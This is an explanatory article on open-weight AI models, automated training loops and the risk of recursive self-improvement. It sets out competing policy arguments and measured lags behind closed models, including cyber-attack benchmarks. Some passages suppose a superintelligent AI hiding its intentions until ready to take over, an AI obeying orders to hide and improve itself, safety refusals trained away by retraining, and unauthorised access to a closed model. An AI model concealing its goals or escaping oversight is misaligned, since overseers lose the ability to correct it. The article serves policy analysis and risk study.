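# Open-weight models, automated training loops and the risk of self-improvement

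## What open-weight models, training loops and self-improvement are

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or the developer's partners, and the public can use it only as a service, if at all. Developers improve both kinds by training them, and AI agents (language models that use tools to work through a task over many steps) now do part of that training. This raises the question of whether someone could use agents to train better and better versions of a downloaded model, catch up with the best closed models, and perhaps start a process in which each AI system builds a more capable successor with little human help.

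### Weights, training and what a download allows

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs probabilities for the next piece of text. The numbers that determine its behaviour are called parameters, or weights. On 4 November 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI put the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro online, 2.8 trillion numbers in a file of about 1.56 terabytes, according to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026). Running the model takes a server with around eight of Nvidia's specialised chips, so only people who can buy or rent one can run it. Developers usually keep the training data and methods private, which is why People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that "open source", when applied to AI models, mainly means open weights. Others can still train a model further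 from its weights alone.

Training has two stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, and each error shifts the weights slightly. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but hasn't been trained for conversation. In November 2026, Baidu published a base model called ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base for developers who want to adapt it themselves. Post-training is all the training that follows. Its simplest form is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good replies. Another form is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each one (for example, whether code passes its tests or a number is right), and the training step makes the successful patterns more likely. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio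 (2026) credits this method with many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics, but doubts that such gains carry over to everything else a self-improving system would need.

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The stronger model can be closed, because someone can train on its answers without access to its weights.

A customer of a closed model sends text and gets text back, on terms the developer sets and can change. Someone who has the weights can update all of them, which is called full fine-tuning, or train a small add-on instead. A common add-on, the low-rank adapter, leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it, giving $W + BA$. If $W$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 32 contains 320,000. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This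 Week* (Raschka, 2026) describes BTL-3, an adapter of that rank for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, aimed at coding agents.

The holder can also merge several fine-tuned variants of one model by combining their weights, which a service does not normally permit. Nor does a developer's usage limit apply, so they can generate as many outputs as their hardware allows, which matters a good deal when a training method uses millions of attempts. They can also run many copies at once, as an automated research group would need to. A developer can close an account or withdraw a service, but it cannot delete copies of the weights on other people's drives. Licences do set conditions (Moonshot requires very large operators to make a separate agreement), but these do not technically prevent anyone from using the model.

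Releasing a model's weights also lets people run it on computers its developer doesn't own. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) pointed out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights would let other organisations host and modify the model.

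Most of the leading open-weight families of late 2026 are Chinese: Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Z.ai's GLM, and the models from Tencent, Xiaomi and MiniMax, which Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) lists among the most heavily used. In France, Mistral has released the weights of Mistral Large 4, and in the United States, Nvidia publishes the Nemotron family.

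### Self-training, agent-run post-training and the closed loop

People use "self-improvement" for quite different arrangements, and much of the confusion about open-weight models comes from running them together.

In self-training, a model is trained on its own outputs after they have been checked or filtered. Suppose a researcher has ten thousand algebra problems with known answers. The model writes sixteen solutions to each, a program discards those with the wrong final answer, and the researcher fine-tunes the model on the rest and repeats the process. STaR, a method from 2022, works roughly like this. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and puts 340 of them in the category that includes such methods. A person still picks the problems, provides the checker and decides when to stop.

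In agent-run post-training, an AI agent does more of the researcher's job. For example, someone might give an agent a downloaded base model, a few chips and a weekend, and ask it to raise the model's score on a chemistry test as high as it can. The agent chooses data, writes the training code, launches runs, reads the results and tries again. The agent can be a different model from the one it trains.

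A small public example comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team. According to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, he had cut the training time of Nanochat, a chatbot about as capable as the 2019 model GPT-2, to just over two hours on one eight-chip computer. In March 2026 he gave the job to an agent called Autoresearch, which cut the time to one hour and 39 minutes within a week. The changes were mundane, such as better starting values for the run, but Karpathy had missed them. The agent was tuning the training of a tiny model from scratch, which is not strictly post-training, but here too a human set the target and the agent did the rest.

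Autoresearch made nanochat train faster but did not become better at research itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) makes the general point that agents raise the efficiency of the things they work on, while the efficiency of the research process stays fixed.

A closed loop removes that limit. In this loop, a model trains a more capable successor, which is a better researcher and trains its own successor in turn. The debate over open weights is about the risk from this loop. Self-training and agent-run training can also make a model more capable, and possibly more dangerous, but they depend on someone to keep setting targets.

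Researchers have publicly demonstrated self-training and agent-run training many times, but nobody has publicly demonstrated a closed loop in which each model builds a better general successor. Hindustan Times reported in mid-2026 that large models could build small ones on their own, and other large ones with human help, but that none could build its own successor. Chen and colleagues found that a human nearly always audits the outcomes in the papers they surveyed. They add that outsiders see only what leading AI companies publish about their internal work. The lack of a public demonstration is therefore decent evidence about the methods that a downloader could copy today, but weaker evidence about work inside the companies.

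An agent can also improve without any change to its weights by editing its harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats harness changes as a separate path, typically faster and easier to undo than retraining. Someone who rents a closed model can change the harness too, so this is not where open weights make the most difference.

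From here on, "self-improvement process" means a closed loop that continues over several generations, with AI doing most of the research work. It need not be a single program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a distributed arrangement of agents, humans, automated evaluators and computers, in which each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for further improvement. Growth in the share of research work done by AI does not by itself show that such a process is under way.

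### From Good's argument to present definitions

The idea goes back to Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966, often dated 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

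The failed forecast does not refute the argument, but the word "unquestionably" overstates it. Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement may be small, and the next may be much harder to find. If the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster than the machines' ability to find them, progress slows and there is no explosion.

In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO modified its own rules of thumb for solving problems, but Ren and colleagues report that its success depended heavily on a user who judged the results and removed the bad rules by hand. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 would, in theory, do this judging itself by rewriting its code only after proving that the change will help. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes his meaning as improvement in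 a system's capacity to improve, and not merely in its performance at tasks. The algebra example above does not meet that definition unless better algebra also leads to better training.

The phrase became widely known in June 2026 through Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported how much of the company's development work its Claude models were doing. They defined it strictly, as an AI system that can fully autonomously design and develop its own successor, and wrote, "We are not there yet." METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed how people use the term and found that Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk apply it more loosely, to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster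 than exponential.

This explains how informed people can disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun while agreeing on nearly all the facts. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the next (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Los Angeles Times). He is right under the loose definition, but nobody has achieved it under Anthropic's. OpenAI treats it as a matter of degree and reports its "progress toward" the goal.

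### Two questions that need separate answers

For open-weight models, the general worry raises two questions. Can looped training take an open-weight model to the frontier, meaning the highest capability any model has reached at a given date? And can it sustain self-improvement?

An open-weight model could plausibly match closed models, since open-weight releases have mostly arrived two to six months behind comparable closed ones, according to Raschka's count as reported in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026). But the developers of those closed models have not fully automated their own research loop. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Anthropic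 said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its model research and development, under human supervision. An open-weight model that matched these systems would give anyone who downloaded it a very capable research assistant, but not a process that runs by itself.

Nor would full automation of research settle the second question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why with a small model. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level), $\dot{A}$ the rate at which research improves it, and $C$ the capability of the AI systems that help with the research. An elasticity $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the percentage change in $Y$ that follows from a one per cent change in $X$. With human labour and computing power held fixed, progress accelerates by itself only if

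$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first term measures how much past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. The second measures the loop through AI, in which better algorithms make more capable systems and those systems find better algorithms. In an invented example, if the first term is 0.4 and the two links of the loop are 0.5 and 0.8, the second term is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the total is 0.8. Each round of research would then bring a smaller percentage gain than the last, even if AI did all the research. If the second link were 1.4 instead of 0.8, the total would be 1.1 and the gains would grow. Self-improvement could continue for several generations below the threshold, but it would slow down.

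Cunningham and colleagues made what they call a back-of-the-envelope estimate of how close the industry is to progress that sustains its own acceleration. That would happen if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI capability, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising. The estimate is for companies with far more computing power than most people who download a model.

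Self-improvement also doesn't require a model that leads in general ability. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that self-amplification begins when the strength of feedback around the whole loop, including hardware, crosses a threshold, not when a system reaches a particular level of intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy pays for. An open-weight model could therefore trail the frontier at law, medicine and conversation and still be good enough at AI research to sustain self-improvement, if its owner had enough chips.

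## Four views on open weights and self-improvement

Some writers think the prospect of self-improvement makes open weights a serious danger, some think open weights hardly matter to self-improvement, and some want developers to release more open weights. Their reasoning comes down to four arguments, but the writers don't divide neatly into four camps. Nathan Lambert defends two of the arguments, and people who agree that a few companies will control self-improvement can still disagree about whether that is good. Few of these writers state every step of their argument, and several had other dangers in mind, such as hacking or dependence on foreign suppliers.

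### Spread: too many actors to stop

*AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, describes an intelligence explosion that begins inside a leading AI company. The essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* objects that such scenarios leave out open models. Armed forces already use open models in combat drones in Ukraine and the Middle East. The essay also predicts more experiments like ChaosGPT, an agent that someone instructed in 2023 to destroy humanity. North Korea, Iran and Russia may never train a frontier model, but they have armies, hackers and computers, and the essay warns about what they could do with an open model only a year behind the frontier.

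Applied to self-improvement, the argument goes like this:

1. Open-weight models will become good enough at AI research to build more capable successors.
2. Anyone with the weights and enough computers could then start a self-improvement process, and nobody could take the weights back.
3. Some of these people and governments will be reckless or hostile, or will fear that a rival is about to move first.
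4. Nobody can find and stop all of them.
5. So someone will eventually start a process that runs out of control, or use one to overpower everyone else.

This conclusion holds even if AI systems never turn against their owners. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people, along with the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. Nielsen thinks many people wrongly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. An AI that obeyed its user perfectly would also obey an order to hide, improve itself and attack. Training the model to refuse such orders would not help much, because anyone with the weights can retrain it, as Scott Alexander points out in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

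AI agents can already download and fine-tune an open-source language model by themselves, which completes part of the first step sooner than researchers expected. Almost 3,000 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that AI could do this as soon as 2028, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025). Fine-tuning a model is still a much smaller job than building a successor.

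This argument has a tension, though. To be this dangerous, self-improvement has to give whoever achieves it a large advantage over everyone else. The first to achieve it, probably a leading company or a government, could then use that advantage to stop later attempts. If the advantage is too small for that, a latecomer would face defenders whose systems are at least as good as its own.

Someone who accepts the argument can answer that the leader may not stop the others even if it can. Stopping them might require sabotaging data centres in other countries, including some with nuclear weapons, and a cautious government could keep putting that off. An attacker who doesn't mind the damage has an easier job. Nine states have nuclear weapons and have so far avoided nuclear war, but a model that anyone can download would have far more owners.

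How good this answer is depends on whether advanced AI makes attack easier than defence. That seems plausible for biological weapons but is much less clear elsewhere. Alexander expects defenders to keep the advantage, provided the closed models are under control.

### Concentration: the process stays with a few developers

A lot depends on the words "enough computers". danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, calls recursive self-improvement the biggest current problem that humans face from AI, and wants governments to stop frontier development. One might expect someone with that opinion to want open weights banned as well. But danielms, who discloses working at a company that serves open-weight models, thinks a ban is unnecessary:

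1. A self-improvement process takes a great deal of compute, both to train models and to do the research.
2. It also takes very capable research agents, and the best of these are internal models that the leading developers have not released.
3. Current open-weight models are not intelligent enough, and cannot work for long enough, to do the job instead.
4. The leading developers' advantage in AI research is probably growing.
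5. So the process will start inside those companies, and the release of open weights will do little to change that.

Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at the non-profit Forethought, provides much of the reasoning behind the claim about compute, although he was discussing large companies, not open weights. He told Transformer that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers are behind AI's biggest innovations. A company whose AI matched them could run thousands or millions of copies, but the copies and the experiments they design would need chips. Davidson called limited compute the strongest objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. If a shortage of chips could stop the largest companies, it would stop someone with a few rented servers much earlier.

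Defenders of open models agree that leading models are expensive to train. In Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* (2025), Lambert estimates that the United States would need several clusters of at least 10,000 leading chips to lead in open models, and that splitting the money among many small projects would not produce leading models. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars.

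The claim about unreleased models has become stronger since 2025. Most researchers who spoke to Transformer that year thought companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, explained the lack of better products by saying, "The reason they don’t release it is that they don’t have it." Davidson expected this to change once internal systems were doing most of the research, because a company would then gain more from keeping its best model to itself. There are also signs of secrecy about methods. Salvaggio reports that when METR reviewed Anthropic's research in November 2026, Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it could help other companies develop similar techniques.

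Alexander changed his mind about openness for similar reasons. In 2016 he objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open, because he assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them could be their own frontier lab. He now finds openness less frightening, because people who have open weights "can use it but not improve upon it". People fine-tune and merge open-weight models all the time, so this is wrong if taken literally. It makes more sense if he means that they cannot improve a model enough to reach the frontier.

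Alexander is neutral about open weights. He would rather wait for a first small disaster than campaign for a ban, because he expects governments to react quickly once criminals use an open model for a serious attack. He makes an exception for a takeover by superintelligent AI, which might come without warning because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He thinks open weights add little to that danger because closed models are about six months ahead, which would give people time to prepare. If someone could take an open-weight model to the frontier, that lead would disappear and his reasoning would support acting early.

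Better software is one way around the shortage of chips. Davidson worries that a capable AI could find much more efficient ways to train models and run experiments, so a process that needs a giant data centre today might later fit into a modest one. The usual reply is that the leaders would use the same methods on far more chips and so stay ahead. That is a good answer to the question of who will be first, but a much weaker answer to the worry about spread, because an AI that can help make a pathogen is dangerous even if a better one exists elsewhere.

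The compute argument rules out hobbyists and most universities, but it does not leave only closed developers. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek are large developers that release weights, and governments can build data centres.

People who expect concentration don't necessarily find it reassuring either. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call for institutions that prevent an extreme and hard-to-reverse concentration of power. They want these institutions early, because agreements to share power may be possible only before the explosion begins. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, fears the companies' own progress towards autonomous research. He told the Los Angeles Times that research speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works so much faster than people, and he called the attempt to automate research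 probably the worst idea in human history.

### No runaway: real gains that do not feed an explosion

Both arguments so far assume that self-improvement, once under way, would become something extraordinary. Dean Ball, a policy writer who recently joined OpenAI, thinks much of the alarm comes from confusing weak recursion with strong recursion. He drew this distinction in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in November 2026, writing in a personal capacity.

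Weak recursion is when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for building more railways. Weak recursion is the normal pattern in the history of technology, and Ball considers it one of the strongest forces there. Strong recursion is when a technology can autonomously plan and carry out the development of its successor. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened. Even humans don't do it, since each generation inherits more knowledge than the last but does not design better brains for its children.

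Ball's strong recursion is close to what Anthropic means by recursive self-improvement, and his weak recursion is close to John Thickstun's loose sense of the term. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. Ball accepts this as good evidence of weak recursion, but suspects that the tasks were very often specified by human researchers following goals set by managers. He adds that the companies bought part of the speed-up by hugely increasing the compute they use to run AI systems for engineering and analysis. He describes weak recursion as "bounded by the capital its builders can marshal".

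Lambert made a more detailed case in March 2026, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. By "lossy" he means that some of the gain disappears at each step:

1. A runaway process needs a closed loop in which each new model brings a larger improvement than the last, with no build-up of friction.
2. Agents do well at narrow research tasks with a single score, but building a leading model means balancing many goals at once.
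3. Each additional agent contributes less than the one before.
4. People will go on deciding who gets money and chips.
5. So AI will speed up its own development, but progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

Lambert bases his point about narrow tasks on his experience of post-training. An agent can reduce a model's average error on a test set, as Karpathy's Autoresearch does, without making the model more useful to anyone. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in good post-training is in gaining the last one to three per cent of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. He also remembers the excitement about AutoML, a field that tried to automate model design, when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, but it never changed his job.

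For the claim about additional agents, he uses Amdahl's law from computer engineering. If a share $p$ of a job can be split among $n$ workers while the rest has to happen in sequence, the job speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of a research project can be split among AI agents working in parallel. Three agents would make the project 2.5 times as fast, 30 agents 7.7 times and 300 agents 9.7 times, and it could never be more than ten times as fast, however many agents were added. Lambert thinks a researcher can make good use of three or four agents, that only some people get more out of 30 or 40, and that few could think of 300 tasks a day. In his account, the work that can't be split up consists mainly of the judgement of the best few researchers and the time that experiments take.

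Salvaggio adds that copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas because they have had the same training. He compares the result to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. In his view, a loop needs new and varied input to improve, and each automated step needs a signal that can stand in for a person's judgement. Program tests provide that signal for code, but it is harder to say what would provide it for choosing a research direction. Hindustan Times gives an example of a task outside research proper, negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised, and says AI may take some time to manage it.

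One reader of Lambert's essay replied that a training loop need not run out of good data, because mathematics alone offers an almost unlimited supply of problems with checkable answers, and code and probably physics would follow. Lambert's essay had already partly answered this by saying that a model can get better at such problems without getting better at building models, but argument alone can't settle the disagreement.

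A more serious objection is that AI systems might acquire the human judgement that Lambert treats as the main bottleneck. If they could choose experiments as well as the best researchers, the sequential part of the work would shrink and Amdahl's law would allow a larger speedup. Lambert can reply that experiments would still take time and that somebody would still have to commit the chips. Those limits are a reason to expect slower progress, but they do not prove that a runaway process is impossible, and Lambert claims only that the lossy period will last "a few years".

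His point about money may also apply less well outside large companies. He doubts that such a company would give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of compute to run experiments from end to end. A government might do so if it feared losing a race. The owner of a small cluster could run such experiments without anyone's permission, although the cluster's size would limit what the process could achieve.

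Ball expects that weak recursion could raise AI capabilities faster over the next year or so than ever before, increasing risks in cryptography, biomedicine and chemical design. If he and Lambert are right, open-weight models will still become more dangerous as they improve, but downloading one won't let anyone start an intelligence explosion.

### Safeguard: wide access limits the leader

The general case for open weights predates the worry about self-improvement and is mostly about other things. On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), that compared open-weight models with open-source software. The letter says that developers in the 1980s challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code, and that open-source software now supports most of the internet.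 By the end of July nearly 150 companies had signed it, including OpenAI and Google.

Part of the case for open weights is independence. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* (2026), an Indian editorial, argues that a country which rents its AI from a single foreign supplier can lose it overnight if one government switches it off. Alexander, who is otherwise neutral, makes a similar point about individuals, who can truly own a model only if they download it.

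Lambert also argues that researchers outside the closed companies need models they can inspect and alter. In his 2025 proposal, the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), he wrote that closed companies can explore only some of the promising ideas and spend most of their resources on their next model, while outside researchers work on ideas that may take two, five or ten years to matter. His example is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which researchers had studied largely on Alibaba's Qwen models. Lambert also has a professional stake in this, since he now runs Trillium Labs, a non-profit that works on open science at the frontier of AI.

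Applied to self-improvement, the argument would be:

1. A few companies control the best models, and automated research could increase their lead.
2. Nobody should have to rely on the good intentions of whoever is ahead.
3. Open weights give everyone else capable models that no company can withdraw, and allow outsiders to study them and build defences.
4. Hostile actors will get capable models whatever the careful developers decide.
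5. So a world with widely available models is safer than one in which a single leader controls them.

Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues that "good intentions are not a governance system" and that democracy and open science share a distrust of concentrated power. Automation could make the problem worse, because a company whose researchers are mostly AI systems has fewer employees who might refuse an order, resign in protest or talk to a journalist.

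Lambert (2026) points out in *6 months to live for open models* that an American ban would not keep determined hostile actors from getting a Chinese model. Closed models are not necessarily secure either. People on the chat service Discord gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos while it was still in a very limited private test.

*Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) answers the objection that nobody can recall a released model. Raffi Krikorian is chief technology officer at Mozilla, which signed the letter. He argues that a company can cut off access only for people it has a contract with, and that most of the people Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries about were never customers. Two million open models are already on the sharing site Hugging Face.

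In *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the letter borrows its safety claims from open-source software, where they make more sense. Many people can read a program's source code, find a mistake and publish a correction, but nobody can read a model's weights this way. Mowshowitz adds that an open-weight model obviously cannot have a kill switch. The objection is even stronger for self-improvement. If one owner starts a process that gets out of control, a million careful owners of the same model do not help much unless they can use it to detect or contain the process.

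Krikorian's reply works well against rules that bind only American companies, but less well against a universal agreement to stop. Lambert accepts that a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, though he thinks the world is not close to one. Lambert's remark that "there is no stopping the open-source ecosystem" is almost the same as a premise of the spread argument. He concludes that careful people should have access too, while someone who fears a runaway process would find the same premise alarming. They react differently because they disagree about what the models will be able to do.

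The same goes for Lambert's claim about research. He expects the most progress when the most people can help improve the best models. He doubts that there will be a runaway process, so for him faster research is mostly a benefit. Someone who thinks a runaway is possible cannot simply adopt this argument, because more people working on better models also means more chances for the process to start.

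If Davidson and danielms are right about compute and unreleased models, the previous generation of open weights, run on rented chips, will also do little to balance the power of a company running millions of AI researchers. Open weights would still help with independence, competition and outside research, but they would be a weak check on the leading company when a check matters most.

Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, is closer to the signatories than the public quarrel suggests. It says that it has never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. This statement does not specify which capabilities are dangerous, and Alexander reports that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

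In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complains, with some justification, that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. The Indian editorial notes that Nvidia gains from a world of many small builders who all need chips, and that Anthropic's preferred remedies favour companies that already own the compute. But danielms wants to stop the frontier development that open-weight models follow, even though danielms's employer serves those models. Whether the premises are true also doesn't depend on who gains from them.

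### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Part of the dispute is about values, such as how much misuse people should accept in order to avoid depending on a few companies. But much of it turns on matters of fact:

- **How far do open-weight models trail closed ones, including the models that companies use only internally?** A short lag would leave little of the six months that Alexander counts on. A long one would make open weights a poor check on the leader.
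- **Does training in a loop give a model new abilities, or mainly make it more reliable at what it could already do?** In the second case, self-training alone would not carry an open-weight model to the frontier.
- **How well can agents train other models when there is no single score to raise?** Lambert's case depends on their continuing to do this badly.
- **How much do open-weight developers depend on learning from closed models?** If they depend on it heavily, a process based on open weights might stall whenever the closed models stopped improving or became unavailable.
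- **How much compute does a self-improvement process need, and how fast is better software reducing that amount?** The answer determines whether the possible owners number five, fifty or many thousands.
- **Would a process that started a year late still matter?** In a fast enough intelligence explosion, a year's lead could make the latecomer irrelevant. But if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to design a pathogen, the latecomer only has to reach that level.

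## How far open-weight models trail the closed frontier

Published estimates of the lag range from about two months to about ten, so the six months of warning that Scott Alexander counts on is a reasonable middle guess. Most of the spread comes from the choice of test and the method of counting the lag.

### How to compute a lag

An open-weight model's lag is the number of days between its release and that of the first closed model to score at least as high on the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes, combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores slightly lower, at 150.0. The first closed model to pass Kimi K2.6's score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, at 153.5.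 Kimi K2.6 therefore lags by 153 days, or about five months.

Closed models had matched Kimi K2.6's score five months earlier, but catching up with the best model of the day would probably take longer. On 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4, nearly eight points above Kimi K2.6. Moonshot had gained six points in the five and a half months between Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2.6, and at that pace it would need about seven months to reach GPT-5.5 Pro. This is a forecast, which nobody could have checked in April. People often quote the five-month type of lag when they want a forecast of this kind.

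A lag also grows between releases. When Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro online in November 2026, the model matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, according to the HeadTopics account of Sebastian Raschka's count, although neither model had changed. Epoch averages over every day in its period, so its figures include this waiting time, while Raschka's release-day figures exclude it.

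The scores themselves are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wide enough to include GPT-5.5. Epoch therefore recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and it counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under this very lenient rule, the average lag from January to late May 2026 was four months. When Epoch required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the average rose to six months.

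### Results on general and cyber tests

In a similar analysis in October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at 3.5 months, which its headline rounds to three, and the average gap at 7 points. The 90% confidence intervals were wide, at 1.1 to 5.3 months and 0 to 14 points. Sometimes the gap closed completely. In the summer of 2024, for example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

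The four-month lag for early 2026 corresponds to a gap of 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11. Epoch describes the lag as slightly larger than before, but this is weak evidence of a trend because four months lies well inside the earlier interval and Epoch changed its method between the two estimates. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, is also 8 points. That fits the six-month lag found under the stricter rule better than the four-month one.

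Cyber tests show similar lags. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports mid-2026 results on the institute's own hacking tasks. On 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months before it. AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, where an attack takes many steps in sequence. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. From these results, AISI estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

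AISI said its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. Those jumps were some of the largest AISI had ever seen, and the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched were all older than those two. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind. Counted back from the publication date, that gap means closed models had reached GLM-5.3's level by mid-April at the latest.

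AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had also tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent closed models, although it beat GLM-5.2, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes. One test, ExploitBench, asks a model to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. The American models ran code of their choice in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. Measuring the lag in months hides this difference, because when the frontier has just advanced sharply, a model can be only half a year behind and still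 be unable to do the most dangerous part of the task.

CAISI's general evaluations give somewhat longer lags than Epoch's headline figure. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that model, released in June, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of six months. CAISI places all models on a single scale, on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves half the tasks at some level of difficulty would solve about 91% of them with 400 more points.

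CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, which is not quite the same as comparing closed models with open ones. Alibaba, for example, has kept some of its best Qwen models closed. Still, most of the best open-weight models since mid-2024 have been Chinese, so the two comparisons give nearly the same result. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the Chinese lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests.

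### Public and private tests

The questions of a public benchmark are all over the internet, so a developer may train on them by accident. A developer may also deliberately train on very similar tasks. Either way, the score rises by more than the model's general ability. Private benchmarks make this much harder because their organisers keep the questions secret.

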